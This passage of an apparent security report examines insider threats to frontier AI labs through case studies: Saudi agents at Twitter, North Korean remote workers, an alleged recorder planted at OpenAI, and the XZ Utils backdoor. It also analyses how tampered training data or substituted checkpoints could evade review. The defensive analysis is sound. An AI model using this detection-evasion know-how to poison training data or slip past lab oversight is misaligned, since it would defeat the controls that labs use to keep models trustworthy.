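In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld all the convictions but threw out the sentence. Chen had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a new sentencing hearing for 26 June 2025, and Abouammo left prison that month.

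The latest ruling came on 11 June 2026, when the Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's judgment in *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* and sent the case back. The ruling concerned only the fake invoice. Abouammo had created it in Seattle, but prosecutors tried him in San Francisco, and the justices held unanimously that the trial had to take place where he falsified the document. The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that the ruling did not affect his other convictions, including the one for acting as a foreign agent.

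### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places far more people in foreign companies than any known recruitment effort does. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that its overseas IT workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. Many of them live in China or Russia and use the stolen or borrowed identities of Americans. A helper in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running at a home while the worker controls it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of such laptops a laptop farm.

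Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean remote workers in Arizona. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, her scheme used 68 stolen identities to place workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. The employers included a television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. Agents who searched her house in October 2023 found more than 90 laptops, with notes identifying the company and false identity linked to each.

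In December 2024 prosecutors in Missouri charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that they said had earned at least $88 million in about six years. The managers allegedly employed at least 130 programmers and ordered each to bring in $10,000 a month. If all 130 worked throughout, then

$88,000,000 ÷ (130 × 6) ≈ $113,000 per worker per year

which is close to the quota of $120,000. The workers were apparently doing real programming and doing it well enough to keep getting paid.

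Two later announcements suggest that the schemes were widespread. In June 2025 the Justice Department described one that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, and said that agents had searched 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In November 2025 it announced five guilty pleas in cases that affected more than 136 companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million. The same company may appear in more than one case, so these company counts can't simply be added together.

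Employers have caught some of these workers themselves. KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, described its own case in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024). The company interviewed an applicant for a software engineering job four times by video, checked his references and ran a background check. The checks found no problems because he was using a real American's identity and a stock photograph he had altered with AI. When his new laptop began loading malware, the company's security software raised an alert, and staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes later. KnowBe4 reported no loss of data.

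Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that a typing delay led Amazon to suspect a systems administrator hired through a contractor. The worker's laptop was in Arizona, but the keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon, which is too long for someone typing in the United States. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote the same month that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024. That figure may include people who were not North Korean, and it excludes any North Koreans the company did not suspect.

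One confirmed hire, in the Justice Department's June 2025 cases, was at a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors said someone abroad had used the contractor's laptop in early 2024 to open its files, including technical data under US export controls. KnowBe4 had also hired its engineer for an internal AI team, though it is not an AI developer. None of these accounts identifies a frontier lab as an employer, but prosecutors usually don't name the companies, so the accounts don't rule one out.

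### When the workers steal

Most of the North Korean workers earn money for the state through their salaries, which they risk losing if they steal code. This incentive protects employers less than it seems to, because the workers have access to company files all day and their North Korean managers may decide that the files are worth more than the salary.

In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers had copied companies' code and, after their employers discovered them, threatened to publish it unless the companies paid. The security firm Secureworks had described a similar case in October 2024, in which a contractor copied data soon after starting work. The company dismissed him for poor performance and then received a demand for a six-figure sum. An employer that discovers such a worker should therefore assume that the worker has copied its data. How often this happens is unclear,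 since companies that pay have little reason to disclose it.

Another of the June 2025 cases is more relevant to model tampering because it involved a change to code. Prosecutors in Georgia allege that a North Korean, Kim Kwang Jin, got a job as a developer at an Atlanta blockchain company in December 2020. His employer came to trust him and gave him work involving its cryptocurrency. Prosecutors allege that in March 2022 he altered two of the company's smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and took about $740,000.

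If the allegation is true, an employee planted by a state spent about fifteen months earning write access, then used it to change how his employer's software worked. He wanted money, and the company could see that it was gone, but a lab might find nothing missing if someone altered its training data.

### Recruiting and planting compared

Recruitment gave Saudi Arabia access fairly quickly. Abouammo made his first lookup six months after first meeting Binasaker, and Alzabarah made his about three months after Almutairi called him. Both men were already trusted at Twitter. A planted employee first has to get hired, which may take only weeks, but then starts with whatever access a new remote worker gets. Kim's fifteen months may be a better guide to how long a planted employee needs to reach something valuable.

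Abouammo cost Saudi Arabia about $342,000, including the watch, and the trial evidence concerned only two accounts. Alzabarah seems to have cost much less and produced far more. North Korean workers bring in money, so their government can keep thousands of applications going, and it matters little if most of them fail. A state planting one well-qualified person at a frontier lab would have to spend more on preparation, but it could probably still recover some of the cost from the researcher's salary.

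A recruiter risks exposure when approaching an employee, who may refuse and report it. False applicants face their greatest risk at hiring and in the first weeks, although some keep their jobs for years. If they are caught, they are usually beyond the reach of American police, and the helper who keeps their laptops goes to prison. Recruited employees may have homes and families within reach of the police, and Alzabarah escaped arrest only by leaving the country within a day.

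Recruitment also lets a state choose someone who already has the access it wants. Alzabarah wrote in November 2015 that he had just been promoted, and thanked Binasaker for his support. A planted employee can rise too. In the XZ Utils case, a contributor spent years earning a position of trust in a software project. But if a state wants to alter a particular model soon, recruiting a member of the post-training team who has debts or a vulnerable relative looks quicker than training an applicant and hoping the lab assigns them to that team.

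### What this means for a lab

Identity checks are a good defence against people who use false names. KnowBe4's experience suggests that the check has to establish that the applicant is the person in the records, because a real person's records will be in order even when an impostor uses them. Meeting new staff in person and handing over the laptop there would defeat the usual North Korean scheme, or at least force its operators to send somebody. Labs also need to ask how their contractors, including the firms that supply post-training data, check the people they hire.

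The same checks would not have helped at Twitter, because both men were who they said they were. They would also miss a planted employee who applies under their real name with a genuine degree. Martin and Mercer found that most known insiders turned after they were hired, which suggests that labs should put at least as much effort into what happens after hiring as into screening applicants. Abouammo told the FBI that he had left Twitter partly because of mounting pressure from Saudi contacts. If he was telling the truth, he might at some point have reported that pressure to an employer he expected to help him.

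A lab could make such reports easier by asking staff to disclose gifts and unusual approaches, and by promising not to punish people for having been approached. This matters especially for employees with relatives in countries whose governments might threaten them. Treating all these employees as suspects would be unfair to most of them and would discourage the few under pressure from reporting it.

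Limiting access to what each job needs helps against both recruited and planted employees. Twitter could have removed Alzabarah's access to Profile Viewer without affecting his work. For Abouammo, it would have needed a narrower rule, such as allowing access to an account's private data only while a request about that account was pending. Similarly, a lab can stop the engineers who maintain its training computers from editing datasets, and require the data team to link each edit to an assigned task.

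That still leaves the people whose job is to change the data. A recruited member of the post-training team could make a harmful edit during legitimate work, using permissions that the lab can't remove without stopping the work. To catch such an edit, the lab has to check the change itself, whoever made it.

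## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. He has pleaded not guilty and has not stood trial, so almost everything published about his conduct is an allegation by prosecutors or by OpenAI. Nobody has accused him of altering a model. But unlike the cases at Twitter and the blockchain company, this one happened inside a frontier lab, and it has changed how people talk about the staff of such labs.

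### The recorder and the arrest

Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi citizen who studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). He joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineer on its product team.

The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, of a type that Amazon sells for $24. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. OpenAI determined that this happened on about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which executives used to meet each other, business partners and government officials.

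The room had no camera at the time, but The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near it nearly a dozen times in September. On 5 October, a camera since installed in the room recorded him going in and looking behind the television. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* adds that he left a bag unattended in another room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

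The criminal complaint also relies on questions that somebody typed into AI tools. Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where company leaders met outside partners. In the last week of September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build and hide a recorder. Prosecutors will presumably have to show that he typed those questions himself.

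They charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint gave no purpose for the recordings. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted him on that one count on 27 October, covering about 28 September to 5 October.

### What prosecutors say was on his computer

OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. The evidence of actual eavesdropping came from Alfozan's own computer, and prosecutors described it in a filing on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors had found hundreds of audio files, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". Many of these conversations covered what prosecutors said might be trade secrets. Alfozan had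 allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least some to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

At a hearing the next day, a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings in total, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Only dozens of them captured OpenAI meetings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors said the evidence strongly suggested that he had recorded many meetings that he did not attend and had no right to attend.

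The published dates are hard to reconcile. If the recorder was placed in the building on 28 September, it can't have captured conversations from earlier in the month unless somebody had already used it there. Otherwise, those recordings came from another device, perhaps the one in the bag. Most of the September recordings also seem to fall outside the eight days that the indictment covers. Prosecutors could ask the grand jury to widen the indictment, or might use the earlier recordings only as background.

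### The Saudi contacts and the defence

According to a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October, Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes a May 2026 message, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", to which he answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

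Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in August and September. They say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI AI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly looked for internal messages about the visit.

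The published messages from the royal describe a job offer, which doesn't by itself make Alfozan a recruited employee. Much of the contact also has an innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, he hosted a round table that the minister attended, and he had said on a podcast that he meant to go home eventually. None of this explains why he would record meetings. His lawyers say he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They deny that he has any "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government, and say he let investigators examine his phone.

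The two sides also disagree about his travel plans. Prosecutors said he was "mere days" from absconding because the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence said he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave, and had an interview for US citizenship in November. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports both accounts. The defence's argument about timing looked stronger in October, before prosecutors said that the recordings ran through September.

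His wife told the FBI that he planned to return to OpenAI after the leave, though he too meant to move to Saudi Arabia permanently at some point. She and their son flew out the day after his arrest, and a Saudi military official allegedly paid for their tickets. A government might do that for an agent's family, but it might also do it for a well-connected citizen whose arrest had left his wife and baby alone.

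### "No spy story"

In October prosecutors said Alfozan could face "additional serious charges". EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that investigators were considering economic espionage, the charge that had failed against Linwei Ding. Prosecutors had not filed that charge by the bail hearing on 24 November, and a week earlier they said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, had already questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence of a more serious crime.

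On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. On 24 November, Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

Both men could be right. An employee can have secret material on his computer without having stolen it in the legal sense. Tse was deciding whether an eavesdropping charge justified jail, not whether Alfozan was a spy, and the words "right now" allow for new evidence.

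Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. He may not contact OpenAI employees or see company information beyond what his defence needs, according to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). In December prosecutors asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence has said it will seek a delay.

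### Whether he could have changed a model

When the complaint became public, OpenAI said that it had "no indications" at that time of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" model weights, source code or customer data. The statement covers reading and copying, but doesn't mention training data or whether anybody checked for changes. The omission may mean very little, since a company that finds a microphone naturally thinks of theft first. Still, a lab in this position would do well to check its records for what the employee's accounts had edited.

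Nothing in the public record suggests that Alfozan could edit a training dataset, start a fine-tuning run or replace a checkpoint. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with the company who said it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

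An engineer on the ChatGPT product could therefore probably read a great deal and propose changes to the software he worked on, but that access falls far short of control over a training run. Slipping into an executive meeting room doesn't help, because running jobs on a training cluster requires an account with the right permissions. Alfozan may have learned from Codex who was meeting the Saudi ministry, but being able to search internal documents doesn't give someone the ability to change a dataset.

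Recordings could indirectly help a state that wanted to tamper with a model. Executives discussing research plans may mention who runs post-training, which firm supplies the data or when the next model is due, and the state could use this to decide whom to approach. No filing suggests that anyone had such a plan.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan acted despite strong incentives not to. He had a well-paid job, stock he was waiting for and a citizenship interview a few weeks away.

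### How OpenAI found the recorder

Outsiders alerted Google and Twitter to their insiders, but OpenAI found the recorder itself, about two days after somebody had apparently planted it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* calls the search a security sweep. Ding, by comparison, went undetected for nineteen months. But if the September recordings came from hidden devices, earlier sweeps either missed those devices or didn't take place.

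The sweep found the device but didn't show who had put it there. According to prosecutors, most of that evidence came from cameras. Like the upload logs at Google, the footage of Alfozan near the room already existed, but nobody had a reason to look at it until the sweep. The strongest images came later from the new camera, because he apparently didn't know the device had been found and went back to check. OpenAI says its own models helped trace the device to an employee, but has given few details.

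The questions typed into AI tools partly test Banerjee's idea that an attacker who relies on AI will leave a readable trail of instructions. There was a trail in this case, but the questions on the company's own tool were about rooms and calendars, which new employees ask about all the time. The incriminating questions allegedly went to a family account, which an employer normally can't see. A lab that relies on reading prompts to catch insiders should expect them to do their planning on accounts outside its view.

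A sweep works without anyone suspecting a particular employee, because it looks for things that shouldn't be there. A lab can do something similar for models by regularly comparing its stored files with a trusted record of what they should contain.

### What labs now do about their staff

Labs were warning employees about spies before the arrest. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, OpenAI's training sessions include a story about a stranger who brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. Other scenarios involve offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and seduction. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case somebody has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

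These sessions mainly teach people to protect information from outsiders. An employee who has heard the playground story might also recognise a real attempt to recruit them and report it, but the sessions do nothing to stop someone who has already agreed to help.

Labs have also hired people who used to hunt spies. A Financial Times investigation, summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its personnel strictly. In its stock market listing documents, it wrote that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states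 and competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

Separation is the measure most relevant to tampering. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and has different access rules for areas where outsiders attend meetings. These barriers would make it harder to plant a microphone, but they would do less to stop someone from editing a dataset at their own desk unless the lab also divides computer permissions in the same way.

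OpenAI has also been improving its computer security, apparently after years of complaints. In 2023 one of its researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could infiltrate the company. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, doubts that any lab's leaders will accept slowing down to be safer.

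Even careful vetting of employees doesn't stop an intruder who takes over an employee's account from using that employee's access. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the company's main code repository. They told OpenAI, and the company thanked them.

### The dispute over foreign staff

Many of the people who build frontier models in the United States, including at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, are foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals at such companies a security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

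Since Alfozan's arrest, Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has argued that weak federal oversight and foreign nationals at AI companies together put sensitive information at risk. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, she points out that a rival can benefit just from knowing what a lab is working on and with whom, without stealing a whole model. A recorder in an executive meeting room could pick up that kind of information. The same article cites Ding as having stolen secrets to benefit China, although the judge had acquitted him of that in August.

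Those who want to keep hiring foreign nationals reply, in part, that the industry depends on them. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, describe foreign nationals as the backbone of the American technology industry. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them. If American labs turned them away, some would presumably work for the rivals that the officials are worried about.

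Others object that it is unfair to judge people by where they come from. William Pernik, Alfozan's first lawyer, asked the public not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. Three months before the arrest, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argued in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that labs can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk.

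A ban would have kept Alfozan out in 2025, but he was about to be interviewed for citizenship, so a rule based on passports might soon have stopped applying to him. Mulligan's faster route would make that happen sooner for everyone. A new citizen's parents may still be within reach of a foreign government, and the one man convicted in the separate Twitter case was a US citizen. Prosecutions are also a poor measure of which nationalities are risky, because investigators find more cases among the groups they examine more closely.

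Still, it would be odd to ignore foreign ties altogether. A careful vetting interview would ask about relatives abroad, whatever passport the applicant holds. Such interviews are expensive and intrusive, and a company that has hired thousands of people in a few years would struggle to do them well for everyone. To guard against tampering, it may not need to interview everyone. Thousands of employees might overhear something valuable, but far fewer can change the data or weights of an important model, and a lab could afford to vet all of those people closely, including the Americans.

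## The trusted contributor who put a backdoor in XZ Utils

In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a free program that most Linux systems carry, after more than two years of useful work on it. Only someone with a particular digital key could use the backdoor to get into other people's computers. Nobody has shown that Ding, Abouammo or Alfozan altered anything. No court has examined Tan's case, but volunteers develop XZ Utils in public, so anyone can still read Tan's changes and many of the related emails.

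### A small program inside many others

XZ Utils compresses files. Lasse Collin designed its format with a few others between 2005 and 2008, and Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) says it shrinks files to about 70% of the size the older gzip program produced. Linux is a free operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Linux distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu consist of thousands of packages, and they use XZ Utils to compress and unpack many of them. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it.

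The attacker targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers over a network. OpenSSH doesn't need XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and stops a computer's services. The systemd library loaded part of XZ Utils, so code from a compression project ran inside the program that checks logins.

Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) suggest that this made the project an attractive target, along with the low activity in its code repository and a chat channel with around ten active members.

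### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Tan sent a small first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, and Collin accepted the first of Tan's changes in February 2022. In April, when Collin had already accepted four, somebody calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining that another of Tan's patches was still pending.

In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might have a bigger role later. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested Collin hand part of the work to somebody else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

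Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fakes, invented to push Collin into giving Tan more control. He cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else, even in data breaches. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. The pressure may have mattered less than it seems in hindsight, because Collin was overworked and Tan was doing good work.

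Tan's rights grew over the following months. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first change Tan merged alone to December 2022. Cox puts Tan's first published release in March 2023, though Przymus and Durieux put it three months earlier. As co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

Tan also moved into a position to receive warnings about problems in the code. From November 2022, bug reports went to an address that reached both maintainers. In March 2023, Tan changed the settings of a Google service that automatically tests open-source software so that its findings about XZ Utils went to Tan.

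Most of Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which earned credit and attracted little scrutiny. In total Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Reviewers later confirmed eight malicious changes to XZ Utils. Even if Tan wrote no more than 500 patches,

8 ÷ 500 = 1.6%

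so someone who had checked fifty of them at random would quite possibly have found nothing wrong.

### The altered versions and the slow logins

On 23 February 2024 Tan added files containing the disguised backdoor and the next day published version 5.6.0. Debian added that version to its development branch two days later, and Tan started emailing a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40.

In early March, Red Hat's distributions began showing memory errors caused by the backdoor in the new version. Tan published a fake fix as a distraction, then replaced the disguised files and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. On 25 March "Hans Jansen", who had contributed a change in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian updated on 27 March.

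Another developer had proposed that systemd stop loading XZ Utils, as part of an effort to slim systemd down. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and Cox believes it would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. One security researcher speculated that the proposal made the attacker hurry. Przymus and Durieux instead connect the attack's timing to upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases.

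Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had noticed memory errors and logins that used a lot of processor time on his Debian test systems. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a login attempt OpenSSH was bound to refuse took 0.299 seconds before the update and 0.807 seconds after it. Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's own package, then found the backdoor in the versions the XZ project itself had published. He told Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and warned the public the next day.

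That was 33 days after the first altered release. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and nobody has reported that the attacker used it. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* points out that nobody has seen what the attacker meant to run on computers with the backdoor.

Przymus and Durieux call the discovery lucky. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, was not reviewing XZ Utils, and none of the people whose job was to accept or package the software reported the backdoor. If the backdoor had added a delay of a hundredth of a second instead of half a second, he might never have looked. He also needed skill and patience to follow up a delay that most people would have ignored.

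### Who was behind it

As of July 2026, nobody had publicly identified Jia Tan, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026). The name could belong to one person or a team.

Investigators looked for clues in the time zones attached to Tan's changes, although anyone can set a computer to a false time zone. Most were set eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which fits China among other places, but there were a few exceptions. In April 2024 a programmer named Colomar suggested on the Openwall mailing list (2024) that he suspected the exceptions marked the start of serious work on the attack. Two days later Colomar (2024) called the clue a "red herring" and concluded that Tan's own actions had all carried the same time zone. In his review notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Collin gave ordinary explanations for the exceptions, such as recording a change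 in another person's name with permission.

Many people suspect that a state was behind the operation because it was so patient. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought it fitted the pattern of a hacking group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. These suspicions are based on how the operation was carried out, and a well-funded criminal group might have worked in the same way. It is not known whether Tan was planted as a contributor or acted alone.

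Tan could in theory have been an honest developer whose computer someone else had taken over. Freund thought this less likely, because Tan had been discussing the supposed fixes with other developers for weeks. If the accounts that pressed Collin in 2022 were part of the plan, it also seems unlikely that Tan was honest until 2024. However, Collin and Tan worked together partly in private, and Collin's promised account of how the backdoor got in is taking much longer than he expected.

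### Why review missed it

Tan hid most of the backdoor in test files. A compression program needs damaged and unusual files to test how it handles them, and reviewers can't read these files the way they read code. A note that had been in the project since long before Tan arrived said that people had made many of the files by hand, and that there was no better source to inspect than the files themselves. Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files, which a reviewer could have checked without understanding their contents.

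Projects like XZ Utils publish each release as a package, a bundle of source files that distributions download and build into a working program. Tan made the packages for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and included an altered build file that activated the backdoor. That file was not in the public repository, so anyone who read only the repository saw the disguised files but not the instructions that put them to use.

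It was normal for the package to differ from the repository. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that maintainers add manual pages and ready-made build files to save users work. A program that flagged every difference would therefore flag many legitimate releases.

Some packagers did compare the downloaded package with the repository. A developer on the Debian mailing list (2024) wrote that he usually did this and had assumed that others had tools to do the same. He learned after the attack that not everyone did.

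Checking the signature would not have revealed the backdoor. According to Collin, whose online name is Larhzu, Tan signed the altered packages, and a valid signature showed only that a maintainer had published them.

People who have studied the case disagree about whether better practice would have caught the backdoor. Otto Kekäläinen discusses the question in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto). Open Source Security (2025) calls the attack nearly impossible to detect in its introduction to an interview with him. Malka is more hopeful and proposes building the program twice, once from the package and once from the repository. If the package contains only harmless extras, the two builds should be identical, and somebody should investigate any difference.

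Developers on the Debian mailing list discussed the limit of this method within days of the discovery. In *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), one argued that if Debian had built directly from the repository, the attacker would have put everything there. Another replied that more people build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed. Both points seem right. Malka's check would have caught what Tan did, and it would force a future attacker to leave the whole change where others can see it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will read the change.

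### What open-source projects changed

Within days, Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils, and Arch Linux switched to building it from the repository. Przymus and Durieux list slower changes. Systemd's developers have been cutting the number of other projects it relies on, OpenSSH's developers have looked for ways to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary, and programmers have written new tools to scan packages for backdoors. A second maintainer now works with Collin on XZ Utils.

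The best evidence of uptake is for reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a program from its source and get an identical file. In May 2026, Debian began blocking packages from its testing branch if they are new and fail this test, or if they used to pass and no longer do (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Borisov, in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, reports that over 98% of builds already passed, with 23,728 good packages.

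The XZ case did not prompt all of this. Gevers didn't mention it in the announcement, and the effort predates the case. One of Tan's first patches, in November 2021, fixed a problem with reproducible builds.

Debian's test would not have caught the XZ backdoor on its own either. Gevers's follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), explains that the test tries to reproduce the programs Debian ships, using a record of how Debian built them. In March 2024 the altered build file was already in the source that Debian had imported, so rebuilding the program from that source would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. The test protects against tampering that occurs between Debian's source and the finished program.

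To close the gap that Tan used, a project has to let outsiders rebuild the release package itself from the repository. Malka reports that PostgreSQL, the project Freund works on, has done this. *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs* describes a trial with a small library, Libntlm, whose source package came directly from the repository. There seems to be no count of how many other projects do this.

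### How far the comparison with a model holds

A training dataset resembles the XZ test files in that nobody reads all of it. The difference is that a person can read any single training example, which makes random checks possible. If a share p of the examples is altered and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one altered example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If someone altered 100 examples in a set of 100,000 and a reviewer read 500 at random, the reviewer would have about a 39% chance of reading at least one altered example. The reviewer would also have to recognise it as wrong, which is harder if it looks like an ordinary example.

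AI labs have a close equivalent to the gap between repository and package. Colleagues may review a training run's configuration, but customers get a checkpoint, which may not match it. As with packages, some differences are legitimate. For example, engineers often convert weights to a more compact format before release, which changes the file's hash.

Rebuilding is a much weaker remedy for models than for software. XZ Utils takes minutes to build, while a frontier training run takes months and a great deal of money, and two runs on the same data usually don't produce identical weights. A lab can check the final conversion by repeating it, but to check the training itself it has to rely on records made at the time.

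A lab is also less likely to catch tampering by luck. The XZ backdoor added code that took time to run, but a model with altered weights normally does the same arithmetic with different numbers, so it is no slower. Freund could also analyze the suspect program's code to see what it did, which nobody can yet do reliably with a model's weights.

Freund had no role in the XZ project, but he could inspect everything it had published. Customers of a closed model can't do that. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 summit said users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software can look to the code and the process behind it. The participants wanted to know who had helped make the software in both cases.

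A lab's clearest advantage over Collin is that it knows more about who its contributors are. Collin had only a name and an email address. A lab has interviewed its employees and checked their documents. North Korean remote workers have beaten such checks, but a lab that suspects someone can at least question a real person. A lab also has more people to review changes than XZ Utils, which relied on one tired volunteer. Przymus and Durieux nevertheless expect that companies would also find such a patient attack very hard to detect.

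A lab's logs may be more useful than extra reviewers. Tan prepared the packages alone, and the project had no record of how they were made. A lab's training runs leave records, but these help only if the person making a change can't also edit them. For the same reason, warnings about a dataset or training run should reach someone besides the person who made it. When Red Hat's testers reported memory errors, Tan supplied the fix.

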